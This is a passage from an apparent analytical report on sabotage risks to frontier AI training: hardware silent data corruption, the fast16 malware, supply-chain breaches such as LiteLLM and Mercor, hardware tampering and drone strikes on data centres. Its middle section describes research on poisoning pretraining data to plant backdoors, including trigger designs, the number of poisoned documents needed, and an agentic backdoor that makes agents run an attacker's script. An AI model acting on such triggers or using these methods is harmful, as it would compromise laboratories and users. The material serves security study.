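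Chips can also make calculation errors without crashing or reporting a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most cases in large runs to hidden hardware defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after long use. In its experiments, the errors pushed the model's weights away from the correct values, but the pretraining loss stayed similar, so a laboratory that watched only the loss would have missed the errors. The model may not have been any worse, since many different sets of weights can perform equally well.

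Other errors are easier to see. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that faults could cause brief spikes in the loss, produce invalid numbers in calculations or cause lasting errors in the weights. They built a detector that repeats the latest training step when it finds a suspicious weight update. This limited the damage in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters (learned numbers), and repeating a step takes very little time.

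The effect of an error also depends on where it occurs. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model was making its predictions, errors did lasting harm mainly in the calculations that decide which earlier words it pays attention to. When the software was calculating gradients, the harm depended more on the size of the numbers than on the location. The paper's protection method kept two small models close to a fault-free run and added 1.65 to 6.76 percent to the running time. At that rate, a 90-day run would take one and a half to six days longer, so using the protection could lose more time than the open halt in the example.

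These defences work well against accidents because defective chips are rare, so another machine that repeats the calculation will probably get the right answer. But a saboteur who altered software shared by the whole cluster could make every machine give the same wrong answer.

### fast16

*fast16* (2026), by the security company SentinelOne, describes a sabotage tool built on this principle, with components dating from 2005, at least five years before Stuxnet became known. The tool altered certain engineering programs as the computer read them from disk, so that they gave slightly wrong results, but left the original files intact. It also copied itself to other machines on the same network, so a second computer was less likely to give a different answer. It would not install itself on machines that had certain common security products.

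SentinelOne could not identify all the programs the malware searched for. Symantec's *Fast16*, a follow-up from May 2026, confirmed two of them, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. The malware acted only on full-scale simulations of high explosives, and only once the simulated material passed a density that uranium reaches inside an imploding nuclear weapon. It then lowered the calculated pressure, often gradually so that the curve still looked natural. Symantec concluded that the attackers were almost certainly trying to sabotage nuclear weapons research.

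We don't know how much time the victims lost. Symantec thinks the tampering probably delayed them, but bases this on what the code does rather than on records from the target. The malware covered up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its makers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users may have noticed something odd and gone back to the older version, which the attackers then targeted too. If so, the users blamed the software for a problem the malware caused.

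The malware's long concealment is relevant to how long such sabotage can go undetected. Somebody uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files for malware, nearly ten years before SentinelOne explained it, and almost none of the scanners flagged it. Neither company names the state responsible. The name "fast16" appears in a leaked list that the US National Security Agency used to help its operators recognise other hacking tools, including those of friendly services, so the listing doesn't prove that the agency made it.

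A similar attack on AI training would be easier in one respect, because the computers in a cluster run largely the same software and one change can reach all of them. But a training run tolerates errors that would ruin a simulation. Each step starts from the current weights and pushes them towards lower loss, which tends to correct random mistakes. An attacker would therefore need an error that kept pushing the weights in a harmful direction. The laboratory can also test the model on fresh text to see whether it is improving, a check that isn't available to engineers simulating a bomb they can't detonate. Symantec doesn't know whether a modern version of fast16 exists.

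### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can't get into the cluster may still be able to poison the training data by planting text that the laboratory later collects. The usual goal of data poisoning is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger.

In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported the largest experiment of this kind up to then in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The main runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of limited compute. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document contained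 ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The study found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size tested. The 13-billion-parameter model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

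The backdoored models wrote normally without the trigger, so the study does not show that 250 documents can make a model less capable in general. The largest model was also small by frontier standards, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

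In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested post-training directly in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1 percent was poison, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The poison taught the models to download and run a script controlled by the attacker when they encountered a trigger. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which might naturally occur on that company's own machines. With this trigger and the most effective poison, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of the test requests, compared with 13.1 percent for the smallest model. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's rate was only 10.5 percent.

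The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard tests, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. The 0.1 percent share amounts to 100 million tokens, over 200 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also had some success at 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier study's total.

Poisoning is most likely to delay a laboratory when it affects an agent the laboratory uses in its own research, because the agent could give an outsider a way into the training code and checkpoints. The attack would fail if the cluster blocked downloads from unknown addresses, and nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier model.

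Planted text also has to get through the laboratory's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often comments posted on public web pages would do so. In a sample of crawled pages, 3.4 percent had comment sections. About 72 percent of the comments inserted in simulation survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those then passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13 percent per page. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage.

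Later processing and training can remove some of the poison's effect. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite the text before training, as some developers do, the rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of planted claims. They also trained models on comments that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. After post-training, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the bias, while a model ten times larger kept less than 15 percent.

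That seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, whose attack worked better on larger models. The results probably differ because the two studies planted different things. A bias toward one company over another can affect ordinary answers, so post-training may change it. A backdoor stays inactive throughout clean post-training because the trigger never appears, so there is no bad behavior to correct. If this is right, the more worrying result is the better guide to deliberate sabotage, though neither study tested a model anywhere near frontier size.

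Making a model worse at everything takes far more poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of their data grew. The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. In simple theory, a should be 2, because training brings a model to a minimum of the loss. A little poison moves the model away from that minimum by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss there rises with the square of the distance. Cutting the poison to a hundredth would then cut the damage to a ten-thousandth.

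Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers, which this theory can't explain. They propose that rare, extreme examples in the data are responsible. Learning from such examples preserves useful information but also gives poison more influence. In their simplified mathematical model, the exponent depends on q, a number describing how quickly extreme examples become rarer. It is 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful relative to the size of the model, and q/(q + 2) when the two grow in proportion. If q is 4, these exponents are 1.5 and about 0.67, so cutting the poison to a hundredth would reduce the damage by a factor of 1,000 in the first case but only about 22 in the second. Small doses may therefore do more harm than the simple theory suggests.

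The amount of poisoned data needed is still a serious obstacle for an outsider. One percent of a 10-trillion-token data set is 100 billion tokens, nearly 240,000 times as many as in the 250 poisoned documents Souly and colleagues used. An attacker who wanted to lower a model's general ability would do better to get inside the laboratory and alter the data there.

Poisoning is also hard to fit into the calculation of delay. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through a run, the first will on average appear within the first half a percent of training, so almost no checkpoint is completely clean. A laboratory that insisted on a clean model would have to repeat almost the whole run. Most laboratories would probably block the trigger or train the behaviour away instead, which might take days or weeks. An undiscovered backdoor causes no delay unless the attacker uses it.

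### Known attacks on AI companies

The clearest public case of someone sabotaging an AI company's training occurred at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. Its statement, quoted by Futurism, said the interference damaged a research project of the commercial technology team but did not affect its large models. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* reports that the interference lasted nearly two months and attributes it to frustration over how the company allocated its AI resources.

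Estimates of the damage vary widely. A news headline put it at $10 million (Rogelberg, 2024). ByteDance told TechNode (2024) that online rumours of more than 8,000 affected processors and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, according to the South China Morning Post. If the reported two months is right, one junior employee disrupted training for longer than the six weeks in the worked example. But ByteDance has not published how much work it had to repeat, so we don't know how long the disruption delayed it.

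As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state sabotaging a frontier training run. Some attacks may have gone unreported, and a laboratory could mistake a hidden attack for faulty hardware or a disappointing experiment.

Attacks on AI companies' online services are much easier to see. On 27 January 2025, while its new model was drawing worldwide attention, DeepSeek reported "large-scale malicious attacks" and limited new registrations. Existing users could still log in (The Record, *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*), and the service never went completely offline (SiliconANGLE, *DeepSeek faces malicious attacks after surging in popularity*, 2025). Registration problems continued into the next day.

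DeepSeek did not say what kind of attack it was, according to TechTarget's *DeepSeek claims 'malicious attacks' disrupting AI service*. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* that denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic, had been going on since early January and came partly from American internet addresses. Attackers often send such traffic through other people's hijacked computers, so the addresses don't show who was responsible. A rush of new users may also have caused some of the disruption.

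DeepSeek did not report any damage to its training. A flood of traffic mainly affects the systems that answer users, and a lab can keep these separate from its training cluster. The lab might still lose some research time if it moved chips or engineers to keep the service running, but it could move them back once the attack ended.

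## Tampering with software and hardware suppliers

An attacker who can't get into a laboratory may be able to get into a company that sells to it. Frontier laboratories use much of the same open-source software, hire the same data suppliers and buy servers built from the same parts. They let these products past their defences because they can't work without them, so one compromised supplier can affect several laboratories at once. Even a compromise that damages nothing can delay them, because each laboratory has to check whether it can still trust the products it uses.

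### From a security scanner to Meta's training data

LiteLLM is a free software library that lets programs send requests to many companies' AI models in a standard format. Programmers and automated systems download it 97 million times a month, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Its developers checked their code with the security scanner Trivy, which a group called TeamPCP had already tampered with. According to LiteLLM's own *Security Update* (2026), this is probably how the group obtained the credentials to publish new versions of the library.

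At 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, TeamPCP put a malicious version of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. It added a second soon afterwards. (The Next Web dates this to 27 March, but LiteLLM's own account comes from closer to the events.) The added code searched any computer that ran it for passwords, cloud access keys and similar secrets, and sent them to the attackers. In the second version, the code ran whenever the computer started any Python program, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

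LiteLLM says PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the block at 13:38, which would mean they were available for three hours. LiteLLM's own warning covers anyone who installed the library up to 16:00 that day, so 40 minutes may be too low. At its average rate, the library would have been downloaded about 90,000 times in 40 minutes, or 400,000 times in three hours. Many of these downloads would have been for a specific older version, which was clean.

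The published victim counts all cover more than LiteLLM. Corgea (2026), another security company, cites a reconstruction in which about 434,000 automated build systems in more than 2,500 organisations were exposed, but cautions that LiteLLM alone may not account for all of them. Australian police estimate that TeamPCP's whole campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and stole more than 500,000 credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). The police put the worldwide cleanup cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If about 1,000 organisations shared that cost, the average would be between $100,000 and $1 million each.

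LiteLLM stopped publishing new versions for six days while it rebuilt its release system, compared earlier versions with the original source code and brought in Google's Mandiant security team. It told affected users to replace every password and key on the machines concerned. WaterISAC's *FBI Warns of TeamPCP Software Supply Chain Compromises* reports the FBI's warning that stolen credentials can stay useful long after the first break-in, so attackers could still exploit any that a user failed to replace.

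Mercor, the training-data supplier that lost four terabytes of files, said it was one of thousands of companies hit by the attack. According to court filings and the hackers' own claims, the files consisted of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. If so, most of them would be little help in training a model, and Toner seems to have overestimated their value to a rival. Mercor's clients had more to fear from the exposure of their instructions to Mercor, which could show a rival how each laboratory selects its data, how it wants the data labelled and what it is trying to teach its models. The Next Web reports that the breach may have exposed such details, but nobody has shown that a rival obtained them.

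Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely after the data breach. Contractors on Chordus, a project that taught Meta's models to check their answers against several internet sources, could no longer log hours, according to LLMBase's *Meta pauses Mercor partnership after data breach exposes AI training secrets*. OpenAI investigated the breach but continued its Mercor projects. At least seven class-action lawsuits followed, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). By July, Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach, according to Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026). Mercor was still discussing a valuation of $20 billion, twice the figure from the previous October. Nobody has reported a delay to any of Meta's models, and Meta could have bought similar data elsewhere.

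The attackers seem to have been ordinary criminals. The FBI calls TeamPCP a criminal group in the title of *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), and in August Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, with a total of 14 offences. Police allege that both were "principal participants" and were paid in cryptocurrency, according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026). Another criminal group, Lapsus$, claimed the Mercor breach and tried to auction the files. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, did not regard TeamPCP as a state actor and described its members as "not especially sophisticated", according to Help Net Security.

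The clean-up also benefited from luck that a victim of an intelligence service couldn't count on. A Google analyst had spent months winning a hacker's trust. TeamPCP then recruited the hacker, which got the analyst into the group's private chat. He found a server full of stolen credentials there, and Google sent cloud companies hundreds of warnings to cancel them, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal's *Таємний агент Google викрив масштабну хакерську мережу, проникнувши у їхні ряди*.

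A state could have used the same access more quietly by stealing keys from only a few laboratories. To damage a training run, it would then have had to use those keys to reach the training cluster, because LiteLLM passes requests to finished models and a laboratory has no need to install it there.

### Proven and suspected tampering with hardware

Hardware is harder to tamper with than software, because the attacker has to reach the equipment in a factory, in a warehouse or in transit. Tampering is also harder to detect in hardware, because the buyer of a server can't easily check a finished circuit board against its design the way LiteLLM's developers could check their published files against the source code.

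States have tampered with hardware before. An internal newsletter of the US National Security Agency, published in 2014, described staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, adding surveillance devices and sending it on. In September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon and Syria. Israel had hidden explosives in them and sold them to the armed group Hezbollah through intermediaries. These operations show that a state can alter equipment in transit or act as the supplier itself, though neither involved AI.

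The baseboard management controller is an attractive place to hide malware in a server. This small separate computer lets staff monitor and restart the server remotely, and it runs even when the server is off. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described malware in the management firmware (the controller's built-in software) of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. The malware had erased disks, and it blocked firmware updates while reporting that they had succeeded. This is proven sabotage through management firmware, but there is no sign that the servers were already infected when the supplier delivered them.

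The best-known claim about altered servers has weak public evidence. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to circuit boards made for the server company Supermicro, and that servers with these boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

The evidence of sabotage through power equipment is also mixed. Reuters reported in May 2025 that someone operating from China had disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere the previous November. Inverters convert the output of solar panels into the current the grid uses. The episode led to a dispute between two suppliers, and nobody has shown that a government was involved. Two unnamed people also told Reuters that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made inverters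 and batteries. Undocumented radios are a good reason for suspicion, but they might have been installed for maintenance, and Reuters did not report that anyone had used one for sabotage.

Attackers can also manipulate a building's control systems without a supplier's help. In October 2026, attackers got into refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until shops had to throw away stock, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026). Data centres also rely on controllers for cooling.

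As of November 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a hostile state tampering with hardware on its way to a frontier laboratory.

### The H20 dispute

China has similar worries about American chips. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to sell to Chinese customers under American export rules. The American government stopped the sales in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to answer questions about a possible backdoor, a hidden way to track or control the chip from outside.

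The regulator pointed to proposals in the US Congress. In May, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled AI chips to have location verification within six months of the bill becoming law. Representative Bill Foster also wanted to prevent chips from starting unless they were licensed under the export rules.

A location check can work by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so the round-trip time sets a limit on the distance:

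distance in kilometres ≤ 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little about distance, since the network may be congested. This kind of location check can't switch a chip off remotely, which would need an additional mechanism, such as a licence that the chip has to renew regularly to keep working.

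American supporters of these measures feared that smugglers were getting advanced chips to Chinese laboratories. The Chinese government feared that Washington could locate Chinese data centres or shut them down in a crisis. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and in August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against adding any, saying that hackers and hostile states would find and use them. If every Nvidia chip had to renew a licence, American laboratories would also be at risk, because an attacker who corrupted the renewal service could remotely stop clusters in the United States.

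China has not published evidence of a backdoor in the H20, but its suspicion of American hardware had some basis. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities, trying to catch smugglers, had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China. The devices were in the servers or their packaging, not in Nvidia's chips. The Chinese government also had a commercial motive for raising doubts, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

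Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia told some of its suppliers to pause production, according to press reports that August. Nvidia described its H20 sales in the quarter to October as insignificant. Distrust was one of the causes, along with slow American licensing and China's support for its own chipmakers.

### What Gladstone AI claims

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the most detailed public case that Chinese parts endanger American AI. Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security. They want the United States to prepare for a government-backed project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every task) and argue that the project's supply chain would have to be secure from the start.

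Harris and Harris say the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. They also worry about generators, backup power supplies and copper cables. Inside the servers, they worry most about the management controller. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes 70 percent of the world's supply of these controllers, and its chips are in every one of Nvidia's DGX servers. They expect China to target ASPEED but present no evidence that it has succeeded.

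China could also slow American construction by delaying equipment rather than tampering with it. Harris and Harris predict that Chinese manufacturers will quietly send generators and transformers to Chinese data centres first, while American buyers wait longer. They add that the delays would look like ordinary shortages, which makes the prediction very hard to test.

The claim about a $20,000 attack on a data centre, which TIME relayed, also comes from Harris and Harris. It rests on two remarks about one site. A former special forces operator estimated the cost, and the data centre's security lead, when asked how long repairs would take, replied, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris also say that simple, cheap additions to the building would block the cheapest versions of the attack, and that special government powers could considerably shorten the wait for parts.

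They gathered their evidence over 12 months, mostly by interviewing more than 100 specialists, including former special forces and intelligence staff, laboratory researchers, data centre builders and export control experts. In November 2024 they toured the data centre with a team of former operators, who looked for weak points.

Outsiders can check little of this. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, and Harris and Harris don't say how they chose them or how many agreed on each point. They have also blacked out the methods of attack, the parts at risk and the entire footnote to the repair estimate. Secrecy makes sense if the attacks would work, but it leaves readers unable to tell a careful estimate from an exaggerated one. One former cyber operator says, without naming any, that foreign intelligence services have compromised software libraries used by leading laboratories. If so, this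 would be an important exception to the known cases, which generally involve criminals.

Harris and Harris write that back-door electronics "are known to have been installed" in Chinese-made transformers, citing a news story from the Christian broadcaster CBN. In the best-known case, the American government sent a Chinese-made transformer to Sandia National Laboratories for inspection but has not published the findings. "Known" is therefore too strong for the public evidence.

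The interviews help identify which parts worry people with experience of such operations, but they are weak evidence that China has tampered with any of those parts.

### Delay from suspicion alone

A laboratory that stops trusting a supplier may have to inspect the supplier's products, replace them or wait for another supplier. This takes time even if nobody has tampered with the products, and the delay can do much more harm than the direct damage from tampering.

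Britain's restrictions on Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, provide a rare estimate of the delay caused by excluding a distrusted supplier. In July 2020 the government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that this and earlier restrictions would delay the 5G network by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. British officials had been inspecting Huawei's products for a decade and had found many defects, but they did not believe that the Chinese state was behind them. The government acted because new American sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, and officials no longer felt they could vouch for the equipment.

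| Case | Direct effect of tampering | Effect of lost trust |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 40 minutes to three hours of exposure, and stolen credentials | Six days without new versions; affected users had to replace their keys |
| Mercor | Stolen files, but no known damage to a model | Meta stopped work indefinitely; OpenAI carried on |
| Nvidia's H20 | None shown | Part of the reason for a near-total loss of sales in China |
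| Huawei in British 5G | None shown | Two to three years, by the government's own forecast |

The delay depends heavily on whether an inspection can confirm or rule out tampering. Software is relatively easy to clear, as the LiteLLM case showed. Suppose instead that a laboratory finds an unexplained component in one server of a 10,000-server cluster. If staff can clear each server by taking it out of use for an hour, the laboratory loses 10,000 server-hours, or one hour of the whole cluster's work. If no inspection is conclusive, the laboratory must either keep using servers it doesn't trust or replace them. Replacing them would take about half a year, based on Epoch AI's lead times for tens of thousands of chips.

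A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence is to control every component from the mine to the data centre, and by that standard no inspection would be enough. IAPS notes that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centres, so a laboratory wanting a less demanding test would have no agreed one to use. It also warns that equipment made outside China may be vulnerable, so changing suppliers might not remove the doubt about tampering.

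Lost trust also means that a saboteur can gain from being discovered. If a victim finds that ten of its 10,000 servers have been altered, the attacker loses the use of those ten, but the victim may have to doubt the other 9,990. A false rumour could in principle have the same effect with almost no effort, but it would be unreliable because the victim can choose to ignore it. Meta and OpenAI faced the same breach at Mercor, and only Meta stopped work. A laboratory that believes it is in a close race would probably keep working despite a good deal of suspicion.

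The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that problems training on them were the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned May launch. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips for training. The attempt began before the H20 dispute, so the delay shows the effect of changing suppliers rather than the effect of suspecting one of tampering. It also suggests that a government ban on Nvidia chips with no exception for training could have delayed DeepSeek much longer, because it would have prevented the company from going back to them.

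Restrictions on power equipment are the more likely problem for American laboratories. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises data-centre developers, tells those already building to re-examine equipment they have ordered or installed. Some of it may fall under Executive Order 14421, which concerns equipment for the high-voltage part of the grid, known as the bulk-power system, and excludes local distribution. The order's reach depends on decisions by the Department of Energy. A developer who had to give up a transformer could wait a long time for another, since Harris and Harris say that many critical components are on multi-year back-order. If the rule applied only to new purchases, a finished data centre could keep running, and the delay would mainly affect the laboratory's next site.

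## Attacks on data centres and their power

A new data centre can't open without a transformer, and destroying a transformer may shut down a data centre that is already running. In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres from the air, and the recovery times are the best figures so far for how long such attacks keep a site out of use. Evidence about delays to AI is much scarcer, because most of the sites ran services for banks, shops and households. Only Yandex, the Russian technology company, is known to have had its main training computers at the sites that drones hit.

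### How undamaged chips stop working

Electricity usually reaches a large data centre at high voltage. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear (large switches and circuit breakers) divides the supply among the buildings. Pumps carry coolant past the chips, and chillers or cooling towers release the heat outside. According to Brookings, losing transformers, cooling systems or generators can take a large cluster offline. Many of these stand outdoors or on the roof, where a drone can reach them more easily than it can reach the servers.

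A liquid-cooled rack has very little time if the cooling fails. If the pumps keep running but nothing removes the heat, the coolant warms at this rate:

degrees per second = heat in kilowatts ÷ (kilograms of coolant × 4.2)

An attacker who destroys a data centre's chillers idles the chips until someone repairs the cooling, but probably leaves most of them in working order. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes 4.2 kilojoules, so if a 120-kilowatt rack shares its heat with 100 kilograms of water (an assumed figure), the water is 20 degrees hotter after 70 seconds. Chips normally slow down and then switch themselves off before the heat ruins them.

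In a power cut, data centres run on batteries for a few minutes and then on diesel generators. The generators work well for hours but are hard to keep running for weeks. They burn roughly a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so a one-gigawatt site would need about six million litres a day, enough to fill 200 large tanker lorries. Some operators give training clusters less backup than other computers, because a training run can restart from a checkpoint.

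A fire can stop far more servers than it burns. Smoke and water spread to rooms that the flames never reach, and firefighters often need the electricity off before they can work safely. In March 2021 a fire in Strasbourg destroyed one of the French company OVHcloud's data centres and part of another. OVHcloud also had to switch off two undamaged data centres on the site, and took more than a week to bring them back online. The fire took down over 3.6 million websites, and many customers lost their data permanently because their backups were in the same building, according to DW. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon took more than 600 government systems offline, and two weeks later officials had restored fewer than half of them.

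An intruder could cause some of these failures without a drone. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government in *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* that whoever compromised a site's cooling, fire suppression or access control could essentially shut down its computers. In 2021 the security firm Phobos Group used a default login to get into cooling units from a popular data-centre supplier, and could have changed their temperature settings and alarms, according to Marx (2025) in *Dateline Ashburn*. A laboratory would recover from such tampering sooner than from a fire if its staff noticed in time and could run the cooling by hand.

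### Waiting for a transformer

Large transformers are among the slowest pieces of data centre equipment to replace. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a new power transformer in the United States at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order, and power companies worldwide are competing for them. Makers of large gas turbines, which some AI sites use to generate their own electricity, have sold their output several years ahead. Large data centres are also taking longer to build, according to PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026).

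A long wait for new equipment doesn't always mean a long outage. In April 2013 somebody fired a rifle at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 large transformers. The power company, PG&E, avoided a blackout by routing electricity around the substation. It had the substation working again after 27 days because it could repair the damaged transformers instead of ordering 17 new ones.

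If a transformer were damaged beyond repair, a laboratory could look for a spare or buy one that another developer had ordered. The attacked site might then lose a few months, and the other developer's site would open late. This would matter a good deal to one company but much less to its country. The approach works for a handful of transformers but would fail if an attacker destroyed dozens at once, because there would be too few spares of the right size.

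### Prepared access to power networks

An attacker could also cut off a data centre's electricity rather than attack the site itself. In February 2024 American agencies, including CISA, the NSA and the FBI, said that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy, water, transport and communications organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to cause disruption in a crisis, because its choice of targets and its behaviour didn't fit ordinary spying. According to the security company Dragos, the group spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. China's government denies involvement.

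This is good evidence of access and of an interest in disruption, but weaker evidence that China could keep a particular data centre without power for long. An intruder in a utility's office network may still be unable to reach the equipment that controls the power.

The known cyberattacks on power grids have caused short outages or none. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and the utilities restored it within about six hours, partly by sending staff to close breakers by hand. An attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In December 2025 attackers damaged control equipment at around 30 Polish wind and solar farms but did not cause a blackout.

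A data centre with full backup could keep running through any of these. In July 2024 a power line fault in northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to backup at almost the same moment, which took 1,500 megawatts of demand off the grid. Grid operators had to deal with the surplus electricity, but the backup worked. A training cluster without backup would stop, and its laboratory would lose the work since the last checkpoint, the hours without power and the time needed to restart thousands of machines. The total loss would probably be a day or two at most.

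A cyberattack could cause a longer delay if it destroyed equipment. Idaho National Laboratory showed in a 2007 test that commands sent over a network could wreck a diesel generator. Utilities have since added protection against this failure, and nobody has publicly confirmed a cyberattack that destroyed large transformers. To delay an AI laboratory by months by attacking its power supply, an attacker would probably need explosives, drones or a much better cyberweapon than any seen so far.

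### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates as part of Iran's response to an American and Israeli bombing campaign. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* judges it highly likely that the attack was deliberate, since the drones are accurate enough to hit such large buildings. An Amazon site in Bahrain was also damaged, though Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers and What That Does* (2026) considers it less clear that Iran meant to hit this one. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that Iran targeted it because such sites support the American military.

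RUSI, a British defence research institute, calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure (computers that a company rents out over the internet). Georgia Tech claims more broadly that no country had deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime before. RUSI's claim is safer because Russia had already struck data centres in Ukraine.

Amazon said Iran's strikes on its data centres in the UAE and Bahrain damaged the buildings, interrupted the power supply and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water damaged more equipment. Customers across the region lost access to banking, payments, delivery apps and business software, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026).

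In September, six months later, Amazon said it was still "unable to restore access to the resources and data" that existed only at two of the sites, according to Mint (2026). Most customers had already restarted in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach. The outage of at least six months for some systems fits the six months to a year that Harris and Harris reported for an attack on an American data centre. But it is weak support for their figure, because Iran did much more damage than the cheap attack they describe would, and Amazon had to plan repairs in a war zone.

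Iran also kept attacking. A drone hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain on 1 April, according to a Financial Times report that Georgia Tech cites. Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai the next day. Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, and on 21 July Iran struck an Amazon data centre again, according to Egypt Independent. A data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah was also attacked. Iran's repeated strikes may have lengthened the outage even where they missed, because a company that expects another drone has little reason to install new servers.

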